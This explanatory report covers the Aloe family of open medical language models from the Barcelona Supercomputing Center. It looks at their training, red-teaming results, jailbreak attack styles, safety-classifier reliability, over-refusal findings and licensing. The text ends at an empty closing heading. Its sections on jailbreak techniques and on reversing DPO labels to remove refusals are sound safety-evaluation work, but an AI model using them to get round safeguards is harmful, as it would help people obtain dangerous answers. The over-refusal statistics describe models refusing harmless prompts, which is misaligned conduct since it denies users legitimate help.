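# Ulises Cortés and the Aloe open healthcare language models

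## What are the Aloe models, and what was Ulises Cortés's part in them?

Aloe is a family of large language models for medicine. The High Performance Artificial Intelligence group (HPAI) at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre, has released it in stages since spring 2024. The models answer medical questions, summarise clinical notes and suggest diagnoses, and the newest ones also read medical images. The models are open because the group publishes their weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and further train them. The group also publishes the training data.

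In 2023 and early 2024, the strongest medical models belonged to companies. *Aloe* (Gururajan, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2024), the paper on the first release, named OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 as leaders. Nobody outside those companies could examine or retrain either model. Open medical models such as MedAlpaca, PMC-LLaMA and Meditron performed worse than the closed ones, and by spring 2024 Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 had surpassed them too.

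Companies such as Meta and Mistral were now giving away strong general models, and a public laboratory could build on one of those. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the second release, estimates that building a comparable model from scratch would cost tens of millions of dollars. HPAI already had a supercomputer in house. It also had a record in medical image analysis and a declared interest in the ethical use of AI, according to *SGR2021_ HPAI*, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's description of the Catalan research grant that paid for part of the work.

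### Cortés's posts and his share of the work

Ulises Cortés earned an engineering degree in Monterrey, Mexico, in 1982 and a doctorate at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona in 1984. In 1988 he founded UPC's Knowledge Engineering and Machine Learning Group, where he applied AI to environmental problems such as wastewater treatment. He later co-founded a company that sells control systems for sewage plants. He has been a professor of artificial intelligence since 2006 and head of HPAI since 2017, according to *Ulises Cortés*, a profile by the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB.

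He has also sat on many ethics bodies. The CCCB profile, last updated in October 2023, lists him as a founding member of UPC's ethics committee, a member of the Catalan Observatory for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and an adviser to the city of Barcelona on AI and digital rights. It also lists the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. Cercle d'Economia's *Ulises Cortés* (2024), a speaker's biography from a Barcelona business forum, gives his field there as data governance, the rules for who may collect, share and use data. Both lists are more than two years old, so some of these memberships may have lapsed.

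Cortés's main posts are easier to confirm, but sources differ on his title at BSC. In June 2026 he gave the oration for an honorary doctorate at UPC. The ceremony's booklet, Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Joan Manuel del Pozo Álvarez, doctor honoris causa* (2026), introduces him as full professor of computer science at the university and director of the AI research area at BSC. The second title suggests that he runs all AI work at the centre, but others hold that responsibility. Europa Press' *No estamos cerca de una catástrofe por la IA* (2026) reported in September that Diego Perino directs BSC's AI Institute, and the same month del Castillo (2026), in *No nos va a matar a todos*, described Cristian Canton as responsible for AI research there. An undated staff page, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *High Performance Artificial Intelligence*, gives Cortés the narrower title of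 group manager for high performance AI and Latin American relations.

In his June 2026 oration, Cortés argued, with education in mind more than medicine, that people should not develop AI systems merely because they can, and should first ask what the systems are for. He also proposed asking those who make and sell AI whose problem it solves, what new problems will follow, and which people and institutions it will harm most.

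Cortés's documented role in Aloe itself is limited. He is the thirteenth of fourteen authors on the 2024 paper and the last of thirteen on the 2025 paper. Last place probably marks him as a senior figure, as it does in many laboratories, since the three authors who also hold UPC posts are listed together at the end of the 2025 paper. That paper's contribution statement credits the main contributions to three other people. Dario Garcia-Gasulla led the research, Jordi Bayarri-Planas and Ashwin Kumar Gururajan did the implementation and experiments, and all three shared in the writing. The group's page for one of the models, HPAI-BSC's *Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B*, lists the same three as main authors and adds that Adrian Tormos led the red teaming, the deliberate attempts to draw harmful answers out of the model. Cortés is not credited with a specific task, only included in the general remark that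 all co-authors contributed.

Cortés is also not listed as an author on two related papers. One describes Egida, the group's dataset of unsafe requests. The other, *Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026), covers the models that read images and has six authors, all from BSC. Cortés is a senior co-author of the two papers on the text models and a long-standing head of the group behind them, but the evidence does not show that he designed Aloe.

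### From a general model to a medical one

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has had little training in answering requests. The company that made it usually trains it further into an assistant and releases that too, as the "instruct" version. Aloe starts from base models made by others. It also incorporates the instruct versions and is measured against them.

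The first step is choosing a base model. For Aloe Alpha, the 2024 release, the group tested several open models with around seven billion weights on medical questions and kept two, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. For Aloe Beta, the second release, it tested nine base models on medical multiple-choice questions. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came first among both the small and the large models. Meta's Llama 3.1 came second among the large models, but among the small ones Google's slightly bigger Gemma 2 beat it by nearly three points. The group still chose Llama alongside Qwen, citing Llama's strength in general tasks and its wide availability.

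The Aloe group skipped further pre-training on medical literature, a step earlier projects had taken. Meditron was built by training Llama 2 on some 48 billion tokens of medical papers and guidelines, and BioMistral used 3 billion. The group's reasons were that general base models have already been trained on so much text that a specialised collection probably adds little, and that continued pre-training is expensive. In support, Gururajan and colleagues pointed out that medical models rarely beat general ones. In their own tests, Meditron, with 70 billion weights, scored below the instruct version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. That is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of continued pre-training, because Meditron started from an older and weaker base model. A fair test would compare the same base model with and without the extra pre-training.

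The group instead used supervised fine-tuning, which meant training the base model on example requests paired with good answers. This teaches the model medical content and how to respond as an assistant at the same time. A model trained only on medicine at this stage can lose skills it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so the group also included general material.

The third step is model merging. If two models share the same architecture, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, so the two can be combined weight by weight into a single model of the same size. The group used DARE-TIES, a method that works on the changes each model's further training made to the weights of the shared base. It drops a portion of those changes at random, rescales the rest to make up for the loss, and merges those whose signs agree. For Alpha, the group combined its own fine-tuned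 Llama with Meta's instruct version and a third model that another developer had built on Llama 3. For Beta, it merged each fine-tuned model with the instruct version from the base model's maker. The group hoped to combine the medical knowledge from fine-tuning with the general helpfulness that Meta and Alibaba had already trained into their models.

Alpha owed its lead over Meta's general-purpose instruct model to a merge that included that model. After fine-tuning alone, the Llama-based Alpha model averaged 65.2% on the medical tests, below the 68.9% of Meta's model. After merging, it reached 70.3%. The Mistral-based model hardly improved, from 66.4% to 66.7%, and the group dropped it.

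In the last stage, alignment, the group trained the merged model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The final round used prompts written to trick the model into harmful replies.

### Training data

Alpha's fine-tuning data came to about 500 million tokens, with roughly eight parts medical to one part general. Beta used 1.8 billion tokens in about 2 million samples:

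| Part of Beta's fine-tuning data | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medical data from seventeen public datasets | 1.2 million | about 60% |
| Newly generated reasoning examples | 420,000 | about 20% |
| General data (instructions, use of software tools, long documents) | 400,000 | about 20% |

Medical exam datasets are plentiful, but the recorded answer is often just a letter from A to D, which teaches a model little about how to explain its reasoning. To create the reasoning examples, the group therefore gave a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, each question with its correct answer and asked it to summarise the case, discuss each option, and then conclude. For 6,600 questions from Spanish specialist exams, which came without explanations, the group had the model try again whenever its conclusion differed from the official answer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expected that supplying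 the answer would make the text more factual. Doing so secures the conclusion but can't guarantee that the reasoning is sound, since a fluent model can argue for any answer it is given.

The fine-tuning data also contains more machine-written text than the table suggests. GPT-4 or ChatGPT generated about 225,000 of the samples in the public medical datasets, so Beta, an open alternative to closed models, was trained partly on the output of closed models. Together with the group's own 420,000 synthetic samples, these make up nearly a third of Beta's fine-tuning data, not counting any synthetic text in the general portion.

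Before training, the group cleaned the medical data, removed near-duplicates and discarded the 10% of samples that scored lowest on an automatic measure of quality and complexity. It also used another language model to identify items that overlapped with the test questions, and removed them. The group says none of the data contains personal information.

### Computing and emissions

The group trained Beta on MareNostrum 5, BSC's supercomputer. Cortés (2025), in *Empowering Europe's artificial intelligence and high-performance computing leadership*, presented the machine as an example of the synergy between BSC and his university, and of what science and technology universities can do for Europe. The supercomputer's accelerated section has 1,120 nodes with four Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) each. Aloe's largest training runs used 100 GPUs, around 2% of that section's total.

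The published figures for Beta's four models add up to about 15,770 GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one processor running for an hour. Fine-tuning took 11,556 hours and alignment took 4,212. The two large models account for 92% of the total. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the carbon footprint at 1,772 kilograms of CO2, which they compare to ten one-way economy flights from Zurich to London. Their carbon figure equals the sum of the entries for the final training runs, so it excludes trial runs, generating the synthetic answers, and testing.

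For Alpha, Gururajan and colleagues reported 7,000 GPU hours and 439 kilograms of CO2. (They also reported an energy use of 175 kilowatt-hours, but at their own emission rate the carbon figure corresponds to 1,750, so the printed number is probably missing a zero.) Alpha's total is hard to compare with Beta's. The final runs of Beta's 8-billion-parameter model took only about 655 GPU hours, on more than three times the data, which suggests that the Alpha figure includes a lot of experimentation.

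Public computing time also supported the image models. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that allots time on Europe's shared supercomputers, granted Garcia-Gasulla 50,000 node hours on Leonardo, a machine in Italy, between June 2024 and June 2025, according to *Aloe Vera*, the project's entry in its list of awards. Each node has four GPUs, so the grant was more than twelve times the GPU time used for Beta's final training.

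### Releases

The dates of the first two papers come from the group's own catalogue, HPAI-BSC's *Healthcare LLMs (Aloe family)*.

- Spring 2024: Aloe Alpha, one model of 8 billion weights built on Llama 3. The group dates the release to April; the paper followed on 3 May.
- Late 2024: Aloe Beta, four models. Those with 8 and 70 billion weights start from Llama 3.1, those with 7 and 72 billion from Qwen 2.5. The paper appeared on 7 May 2025.
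- 2025 to 2026: Aloe-Vision, two models of 7 and 72 billion weights, with a paper in June 2026. They start from the instruct versions of Qwen2-VL, a general model for images and text, and the group made them with fine-tuning alone, without a merge. Medical text from the earlier Aloe work makes up about 30% of their training data, measured in the tokens that the models learn to produce.

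## How were the models trained to refuse harmful requests, and did it work?

The safety training worked for the two large Beta models, where it roughly halved the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer. It did little for Alpha or for the small Beta model built on Qwen. The small Beta model built on Llama was less safe than Meta's own assistant.

Most assistants refuse plainly harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that presents such a request in a way meant to get around the refusal. Some jailbreaks bury the request among harmless ones or set it in a story. Others tell the model to play a character who follows no rules, forbid the usual phrases of refusal, or write the start of a compliant reply for the model. Red teamers use these prompts to find a model's weaknesses before someone else does. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that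 get an unsafe answer. The tests produce too many answers for people to read, so the Aloe group used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to label them safe or unsafe.

### How Direct Preference Optimization works

An older method of teaching preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. This is resource-intensive and often unstable. DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the scoring model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. For safety training, the preferred answer is typically a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply.

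For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(good) / π₀(good) ) − log( π(bad) / π₀(bad) ) ] )

π(good) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole preferred answer, and π₀(good) is the probability given by a frozen copy made before this training. The terms for the bad answer work the same way. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of one answer, and the square bracket contains the difference between the two changes. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Aloe Beta's training used a β of 0.1.

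At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the gap is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the gap grows to 10, multiplying by β gives 1, σ(1) is 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313. A gap of 10 means that the odds of the good answer over the bad one have risen about 22,000-fold, but for an answer of 200 tokens this takes only a 5% rise in the probability of each token. The pair's effect on the weights is then little more than half what it was at the start, so pairs that the model still gets wrong have more influence on training.

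### Alpha's red teaming

Alpha went through two rounds of DPO. The first used about 11,000 public preference pairs. For the second, colleagues who had not worked on the model compiled 1,675 adversarial prompts, partly from published collections, and set aside 477 of them for testing. The prompts covered seven topics, including weapons, hate, self-harm and controlled substances, and used twelve attack styles. None of the topics was specifically medical.

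The group ran Aloe on the other 1,198 prompts, kept the answers that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe, and paired them with refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It also added ordinary helpfulness data so that the model would not learn only to refuse.

On the test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.52, or about 19 fewer harmful answers out of 477. The 0.56 was measured after the first round, so the drop reflects only the red-teaming round. The test questions were new to the model, but it had trained on the same attack styles, which should have made the test easier. More than half of the attacks still worked. Gururajan and colleagues acknowledged that safety "cannot be guaranteed" and advised against leaving minors alone with the model.

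Their abstract is bolder. It describes Alpha as "setting a new standard for ethical performance in healthcare LLMs". The paper's other safety tests give that claim partial support:

| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Aloe Alpha | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human moral judgements (higher is better) | 67.9 | 73.1 | Alpha |
| Truthfulness (higher is better) | 51.6 | 56.2 | Alpha |
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (lower is better) | 64.3 | 66.7 | Llama |
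| Sycophancy, changing answers to suit the user (lower is better) | 89.9 | 91.9 | Llama |
| Toxic output after toxic input (lower is better) | 8.2 | 10.7 | Llama |

Gururajan and colleagues attribute the mixed result to Meta's general-purpose alignment, which was much larger than Alpha's small but specialised red-teaming set.

But the abstract compares Alpha with healthcare models, and Llama is not one. Of the seven healthcare models in the paper, Alpha scored best on ethics and truthfulness, with BioMistral close behind on both. Alpha was also the most sycophantic of the seven. Only one other model did worse on toxicity, and only one did worse on stereotyping. The claim of a "new standard" therefore holds for two of the five measures. Sycophancy is a problem in medicine because patients often arrive with a diagnosis already in mind.

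### How far Llama Guard can be trusted

The group checked Llama Guard 2's labels by reading 200 of Aloe's answers by hand. They agreed with the label on 159 answers (79.5%). Of the 41 disagreements, about 38 (92.7%) were answers that the human judged harmful and Llama Guard 2 had missed, and about 3 were answers it had wrongly flagged.

Most of these errors lower the measured attack success rate, so the published rates are probably too low. If the same pattern held on the test prompts, both of Alpha's rates would rise by 17 or 18 percentage points, to around 0.7. The paper does not report this estimate, which is inferred from the sample of 200.

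The 4-point gain is also uncertain because Llama Guard 2 may have missed a larger share of unsafe answers after training than before. That share was 19% in the sample, and a rise to 23% would erase the gain. There is some reason to expect a rise, because the group used Llama Guard 2 both to choose the unsafe answers for training and to score the result. Training therefore pushed Aloe away from the kinds of harm Llama Guard 2 could detect but put no direct pressure on the kinds it missed. Nobody has published a human review of answers from both versions, which would settle the question, so it is reasonable to treat Alpha's gain as unproven.

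### Beta's larger effort

For Beta, the group used more than twenty times as many preference pairs and used the red-teaming data in a separate stage. The first stage had 251,956 pairs, mostly general preferences and medical answers that GPT-4 had ranked, with a small share on safety. The group split this set into five chunks and trained on each once, because the alternatives it tried, such as several passes over the whole set, overfitted or scored worse. The second stage used only red-teaming data, with 24,143 pairs, and took about a tenth of the GPU hours that alignment took.

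The test was better too. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used S-Eval, a benchmark that other researchers had built, with ten attack styles and eight topics, and had Llama Guard 3 label the answers. They compared each Aloe model with the corresponding instruct version:

| Base model | All attacks, instruct version | All attacks, Aloe Beta | Physical and mental health, instruct version | Physical and mental health, Aloe Beta |
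|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The large models improved substantially, including on health. One style of attack, which had worked on Meta's 70-billion-parameter assistant 21% of the time, almost never worked on the Aloe version. Another still succeeded 24% of the time against the large Llama-based model and 21% against the Qwen-based one. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues overstate these results when they credit both models with "remarkably high resistance to all attack styles".

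For the small Qwen model, the success rates of some attack styles changed much more than the average. Attacks succeeded less often in six styles and more often in four, and in two of those four the rate rose by 15 points or more. Attacks on the small Llama-based model succeeded more often in eight of the ten styles, and one style accounts for about half of the overall rise.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that small models are more sensitive to jailbreaking and recommend large ones for critical settings. The recommendation is sound for Aloe, but size doesn't fully explain the result, because Meta's small assistant was almost as safe as its large one (0.17 against 0.15, where lower is safer).

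A likelier explanation is that the earlier training stages weakened safety and DPO then had to restore it. Aloe's fine-tuning started from base models without Meta's or Alibaba's safety training, and merging brought in only part of that training from the instruct versions. Results for Med42, another medical model, fit this explanation. Attacks succeeded 28% of the time against its 70-billion-parameter version, which is built on Llama 3. That is nearly twice the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, though the comparison is loose because the two start from different Llama releases. The paper gives no S-Eval score for the merged Aloe models before DPO, so its figures can't show how much DPO itself contributed.

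The Beta abstract also claims a significant improvement in safety "on bias and toxicity", but neither the main text nor the appendices report a bias or toxicity benchmark for Beta. The closest result is S-Eval's hate-speech category, where the attack success rate fell from 0.13 to 0.05 for the large Llama-based model and from 0.10 to 0.06 for the large Qwen-based one. It barely changed for the small Qwen-based model and rose from 0.13 to 0.16 for the small Llama-based one. These rates measure how often an attacker can extract hateful text, not whether a model makes stereotyped assumptions about an ordinary patient. Alpha's bias test came closer to measuring that, and Alpha did worse on it than Llama. The Beta paper reports no repeat of that test, so its claim about bias is unsupported.

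### The Egida study

A separate experiment shows the effect of DPO more clearly because it left out the medical training. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) applied DPO directly to the instruct versions of the four models that Aloe Beta is measured against. They built the Egida dataset for this experiment, and it also contributed to Beta's red-teaming data. They took 2,949 unsafe requests from nine public collections, sorted them by topic and rewrote them in 20 attack styles, which brought the total to 61,830.

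The researchers kept three topics (health, non-violent crime, and illegal weapons and substances) out of training, along with several attack styles, including some of the styles that had worked best on the original models. This test is much harder to pass by memorising than Alpha's was, because a model has to refuse requests on topics and in attack styles that were absent from its training. For each model, the researchers paired its own unsafe answers with safe ones from two unrelated models.

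The attack success rate fell by 10% to 30%. Most of the drop came from the first 2,000 training pairs, except in Qwen 7B, which kept improving steadily as the data grew. Adding pairs helped more than adding topics or attack styles.

The model family also mattered more than size. After training on only 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The researchers found no explanation in the published accounts of how Meta and Alibaba trained the models. The result strengthens the case that the earlier training stages harmed Aloe's small Llama-based model, because DPO worked very well on a Llama of the same size that had not been through them. But the two projects used different data, so this remains an inference.

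Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that the largest of these training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at commercial cloud prices. A hospital or university could easily afford that, but the estimate covers only a final run, with the training recipe and data already prepared. Finding the recipe took 270 training runs and more than a thousand safety evaluations on a supercomputer.

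The researchers also checked Llama Guard 3, the version used to score Beta. Five of them labelled 1,000 answers from ten models, with three people reading each answer. Llama Guard 3 agreed with the readers 77.67% of the time, excluding cases they marked as uncertain. The researchers describe this as higher than the agreement among the humans, which they put at 75.48%.

That comparison looks unfair to the humans, because their figure appears to count only answers on which all three readers agreed. In the study, all three gave the same label to 726 answers, and two of the three did so for another 247. Counted pair by pair, as for Llama Guard 3, the humans agreed about 81% of the time, even with the uncertain cases included. Llama Guard 3 therefore agrees with a human reader somewhat less often than another human does. It is good enough to detect a fall from 0.15 to 0.07, as with Aloe's large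 Llama-based model, but too imprecise for the 2-point change in the small Qwen-based one to mean much.

### The price in over-refusal

A model can score perfectly on a jailbreak test by refusing everything. DPO on safety data pushes a model toward doing this, since nearly all the preferred answers are refusals and resemble one another. The model may learn to refuse in general faster than it learns which requests it should refuse.

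The Egida study tested for excessive refusals with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the four models in the main experiment, but the large Llama's climbed once training passed 2,000 pairs and exceeded 20% at close to 4,000. It was also the safest of the four, so part of its safety may have come from refusing too much. Its scores on open-ended questions dropped sharply, although its multiple-choice results held up.

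The researchers then trained two of the models on much larger sets. With 50,000 pairs, the small Llama refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in the main collection and 70% in a harder subset. The large Qwen's refusal rate stayed steady even at 100,000 pairs. All these figures come from searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, a method that also counts replies that first apologize and then help.

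Mixing ordinary helpful examples into the safety data, as the group had done for Alpha, might reduce over-refusal. In the Egida study, however, every such mixture left the models easier to jailbreak than training on safety data alone did, and the researchers advise against it. They published only attack success results for that experiment, so it is unclear whether mixing reduced over-refusal enough to justify the greater vulnerability.

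This matters for Aloe because doctors and patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses, poisons and suicide risk, and their questions can resemble the requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse. Beta's final stage used 24,143 red-teaming pairs, about six times the number at which the large Llama began refusing a fifth of harmless prompts. These figures are not directly comparable, because the group trained Beta's large models at a tenth of the learning rate, so each pair had less effect. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested Beta on exam questions, open-ended tasks, doctors' preferences and jailbreaks, but not on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

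## Why does the group want medical models to be open, and how does it weigh the risks?

The group regards openness itself as a safety measure, because it keeps a few companies from controlling a powerful technology and lets outsiders check it. The group accepts that an open medical model can also do harm, and judges that harm by how much the model adds to existing dangers.

### The case for openness

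Gururajan and colleagues began the 2024 paper by claiming that "democratising foundation models is a safety mechanism". (A foundation model is a large general model, such as Llama, that others adapt.) They argued that wide access prevents a concentration of power and brings more oversight to research and deployment. They thought this especially important in health care, where models could cut the cost of treatment and training and give more people access to expert knowledge. In 2025 Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues described a race between open and closed models. They called it essential that the open ones keep up, because they consider access to health care a fundamental right.

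The claim about power is about half right, because open release spreads the power to adapt models much more than the power to create them. With Aloe, a university can adapt a strong medical model without asking OpenAI or Google for permission. But the group can't afford to build a base model, so it depends on Meta and Alibaba to keep giving theirs away. If both companies stopped, the group could keep using the weights it has already downloaded, but it would probably fall behind.

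Open release makes Aloe easier to inspect but its use harder to monitor. Anyone can rerun the safety tests, inspect the weights and search the fine-tuning data for the source of a bad answer. That search covers only the data HPAI added, since Meta and Alibaba have not published the far larger pre-training data for the base models, and Gururajan and colleagues acknowledged that Aloe inherits unknown biases from it. Nobody can see what people do with a downloaded copy, whereas a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can log requests, block an abusive user and correct a fault for everyone at once.

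The group's argument is weakest where it moves from a right to health care to a need for open weights. A free closed service could also reach patients, most of whom have no computer that could run a 70-billion-parameter model. Open weights mainly give institutions independence. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and it can keep using the model if a supplier raises prices or withdraws a product. These are good reasons for a public health system to want open models, but they are separate from a patient's right to care.

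If openness is worth having, open models should keep pace with closed ones, since a poor medical model is of little use. But an open model as medically skilled as the closed ones may also be able to do as much harm.

### The three-risk assessment

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared ten open medical models, including their own, Aloe. They complained that few such models come with full data and training details, although they credit nine of the ten with both in their own table. Aloe is more unusual in having a full risk assessment, which they credit to none of the other nine. Three of those have a minimal one.

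The assessment follows six steps that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It centres on marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what is already possible without it. The group applied the steps to three risks specific to health care. For medical decisions without professional supervision, they run as follows:

1. **Threat.** Someone uses the model to get a diagnosis or plan a treatment and never consults a professional. Access to the model is all it takes.
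2. **Existing risk.** People in most countries already diagnose and medicate themselves, and many trust the internet over professional advice.
3. **Existing defences.** Governments control medicines, only trained professionals have access to diagnostic tools, and public campaigns tell people to see a doctor.
4. **Marginal risk.** Well-written answers can make people overestimate how reliable the model is. Answers tailored to the user's own case are also easier to act on.
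5. **New defences.** The group suggested teaching the public about models' factual errors and training models to attach warnings to medical answers. In 2025 it added guardrails (filters on what goes into and comes out of a model) and separate models that detect requests likely to lead to self-treatment.
6. **Assumptions.** The analysis assumes that a doctor is available, and that a doctor's advice is always preferable. The group admits that many populations have no such access, and that for some of them "the alternative to a healthcare LLM may be no medical advice". In that case, it says, the risk needs reassessing.

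The sixth step could reverse the conclusion. When a doctor is available, every model error that the doctor would have caught counts as added harm. For patients without a doctor, the comparison is with their own guess, and an imperfect model might do more good than harm. It could also do more harm, for instance by reassuring someone who would otherwise have made a long trip to a clinic. The group has not published the reassessment it calls for, even though its argument about access is strongest for people without doctors. A trial in a region with few doctors, comparing patients with and without the model, would be far more informative than another exam benchmark.

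This risk also doesn't fit the six steps well. The first step is to identify the malicious actors, and the group names anyone who doesn't understand the limits of these models, which makes the patient who gets hurt the "malicious actor". Refusing jailbreaks does little for that patient, who is asking an ordinary question in good faith. Sycophancy matters more, and the group itself warns that a model that agrees with its user can feed self-delusion. Alpha did badly on sycophancy, and the group published no test of it for Beta.

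The second risk is impersonation. A fraudster could use Aloe to write convincing medical text and pose as a clinician online. They would need a way to gain initial trust, such as a fake clinic website, and hardware fast enough for live chat. To deceive a particular patient, they would also need to know that person's medical history. Fake doctors already exist, and professional registration is the main defence against them. The group thinks a medical model raises the risk wherever people don't meet face to face. It recommends public education, in-person appointments for critical care and laws that require labels on AI-generated text. In 2025 it also recommended watermarks and checks that the other party is human.

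The group is inconsistent about the current scale of such fraud, saying in its summary that it makes billions of dollars but in its detailed assessment that it makes millions. The group also assumed that slow responses and text-only exchanges would limit the danger, though it warned that voice models could extend it. That assumption is now out of date because AI systems that hold spoken conversations in real time are common.

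The third risk is access to information about dangerous substances or procedures. Libraries, Wikipedia and the dark web already hold this material, though authors often leave out the details needed to cause harm. A model can gather it and explain it to people who could not have pieced it together themselves. The group assumes that the ingredients remain much harder to obtain than the information. It relies mainly on safety training as a defence, but concedes that jailbreaks still overcome it.

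For extreme cases, the 2025 version proposes separate models trained on highly sensitive data and open only to licensed users. This is a significant concession, since the group would accept restricted access to the most dangerous knowledge. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe the assessment as a complete reproduction of the 2024 one, but it adds this proposal and other defences.

The group does not measure marginal risk for any of the three, and it never weighs them together against the benefits of release. Its baseline is also questionable. It compares Aloe with books, websites and existing fraud, but by the time Beta appeared anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, which scored within a point of the Llama-based Aloe models on medical exams. A fair assessment has to use the same baseline for risks and benefits, and compared with that assistant, Aloe adds very little risk and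 very little access to medical knowledge.

### Licences and permitted uses

The group released only the final version of Alpha, which had undergone safety training, and cited responsibility as the reason. The licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, lets people copy and adapt the model if they give credit and don't use it commercially. The group also ruled out using the model for clinical practice, diagnosis or any other health advice.

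Withholding the earlier versions gave little protection, because the group also published the training data and the merge settings. Anyone with suitable hardware could repeat the training and merging but leave out the safety training. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Beta model took about 550 GPU hours, which a small company could manage.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe Beta's licence as permissive, which normally implies that commercial use is allowed. That was accurate for at least one model in March 2025, when HPAI's page for its small Qwen-based model, *Qwen2.5 Aloe Beta 7B*, offered the group's changes under CC BY 4.0 and described the Beta models as compatible with commercial use. HPAI's page for the small Llama-based model carried a badge for Meta's Llama 3.1 licence that spring.

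The terms have since become stricter. The newer version of that page from HPAI-BSC limits use of the group's changes to non-commercial research, without explanation. The Qwen-based model's licence seems to have changed too, since the software company Mixpeek now tags the model as non-commercial in its listing, *Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B*, though a third-party tag is weaker evidence than the group's own page. Mixpeek's entry for a later image model, *Aloe-Vision-72B-AR*, also shows a non-commercial licence.

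The largest Beta model had a further restriction from the start, which HPAI could not waive. It was built on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and Alibaba requires special arrangements for commercial use of that model, according to *More, Better Open Source Options*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the Qwen release.

The stricter terms also bind only some users, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. A company that obtained the small Qwen-based model under the earlier licence can keep using it commercially.

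The model pages for Beta repeat Alpha's ban on clinical practice, diagnosis and health advice. They also advise that a human expert should always supervise Aloe "in production", which is hard to reconcile with the ban unless "production" means something other than care. The training data also suggests clinical use, with about 140,000 examples of diagnosis and 19,000 of treatment planning. The group tested Beta on questions from a Reddit health forum, partly because it expects people to ask language models for such advice.

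A ban is sensible for a research model that has not gone through clinical trials. But the argument about access then depends on someone later turning Aloe into a tested medical product. The non-commercial licence now prevents companies from doing that without the group's permission.

Gururajan and colleagues called for strong regulation of language models in health care, citing a 2023 *Nature Medicine* article by Stephen Gilbert and colleagues. Its title states that such chatbots "require approval as medical devices". In the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. The ban on clinical use therefore probably keeps Aloe itself outside the device rules, but a company selling a diagnostic tool built on it would need approval for that tool.

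### Can anyone undo a release?

Critics' main objection to open weights is that release is permanent. If someone finds a serious flaw in Aloe, the group can publish a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies that people already have.

Users can also remove the safety training. Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount of further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In its Egida experiments, the group used DPO to make models safer for an estimated $20 or less each. DPO trains a model to favour whichever answer is labelled "preferred", so someone who swapped the labels could use the same method to train a model to comply, probably at a similar cost.

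The jailbreak tests therefore measure protection against people who write clever prompts, not against people who retrain the model. Several defences in the risk assessment are similarly limited, because warnings, guardrails and detector models work only while whoever runs Aloe leaves them on. Controls on medicines and the registration of doctors don't depend on that person's cooperation, so they are more reliable defences for an open model.

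Some researchers propose leaving dangerous material out of pre-training so that attackers can't extract it from the model. HPAI can't do this for Aloe because it builds Aloe on other developers' base models. Leaving the material out would also be difficult in medicine, where doctors need to know which doses are lethal in order to avoid them.

The group answers concerns about risk with two arguments, marginal risk and public scrutiny. The marginal risk argument is a good one for the present Aloe models. Someone who wants dangerous medical information can already download a Llama or Qwen base model, which has had little training in refusing requests, so withholding Aloe would hardly slow that person down. The argument will weaken as models improve, because a model that can explain what no public source explains would add a real danger. It also has a flaw when developers apply it to one release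 after another, because each model may add only a little risk to the one before while the total keeps growing.

Scrutiny is a less complete answer to the risks because, although outsiders may find faults that the group missed, a correction only helps people who install it. The underlying problem, as Gururajan and colleagues conceded, is that limiting access to models is even harder than limiting access to certain books.

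On balance, releasing Aloe looks defensible, because the most likely harm is that a patient trusts a wrong answer, which patients can already get from many other assistants. This judgement is based on what these models can do, and it might not hold for a much more capable successor.

### Cortés's own statements

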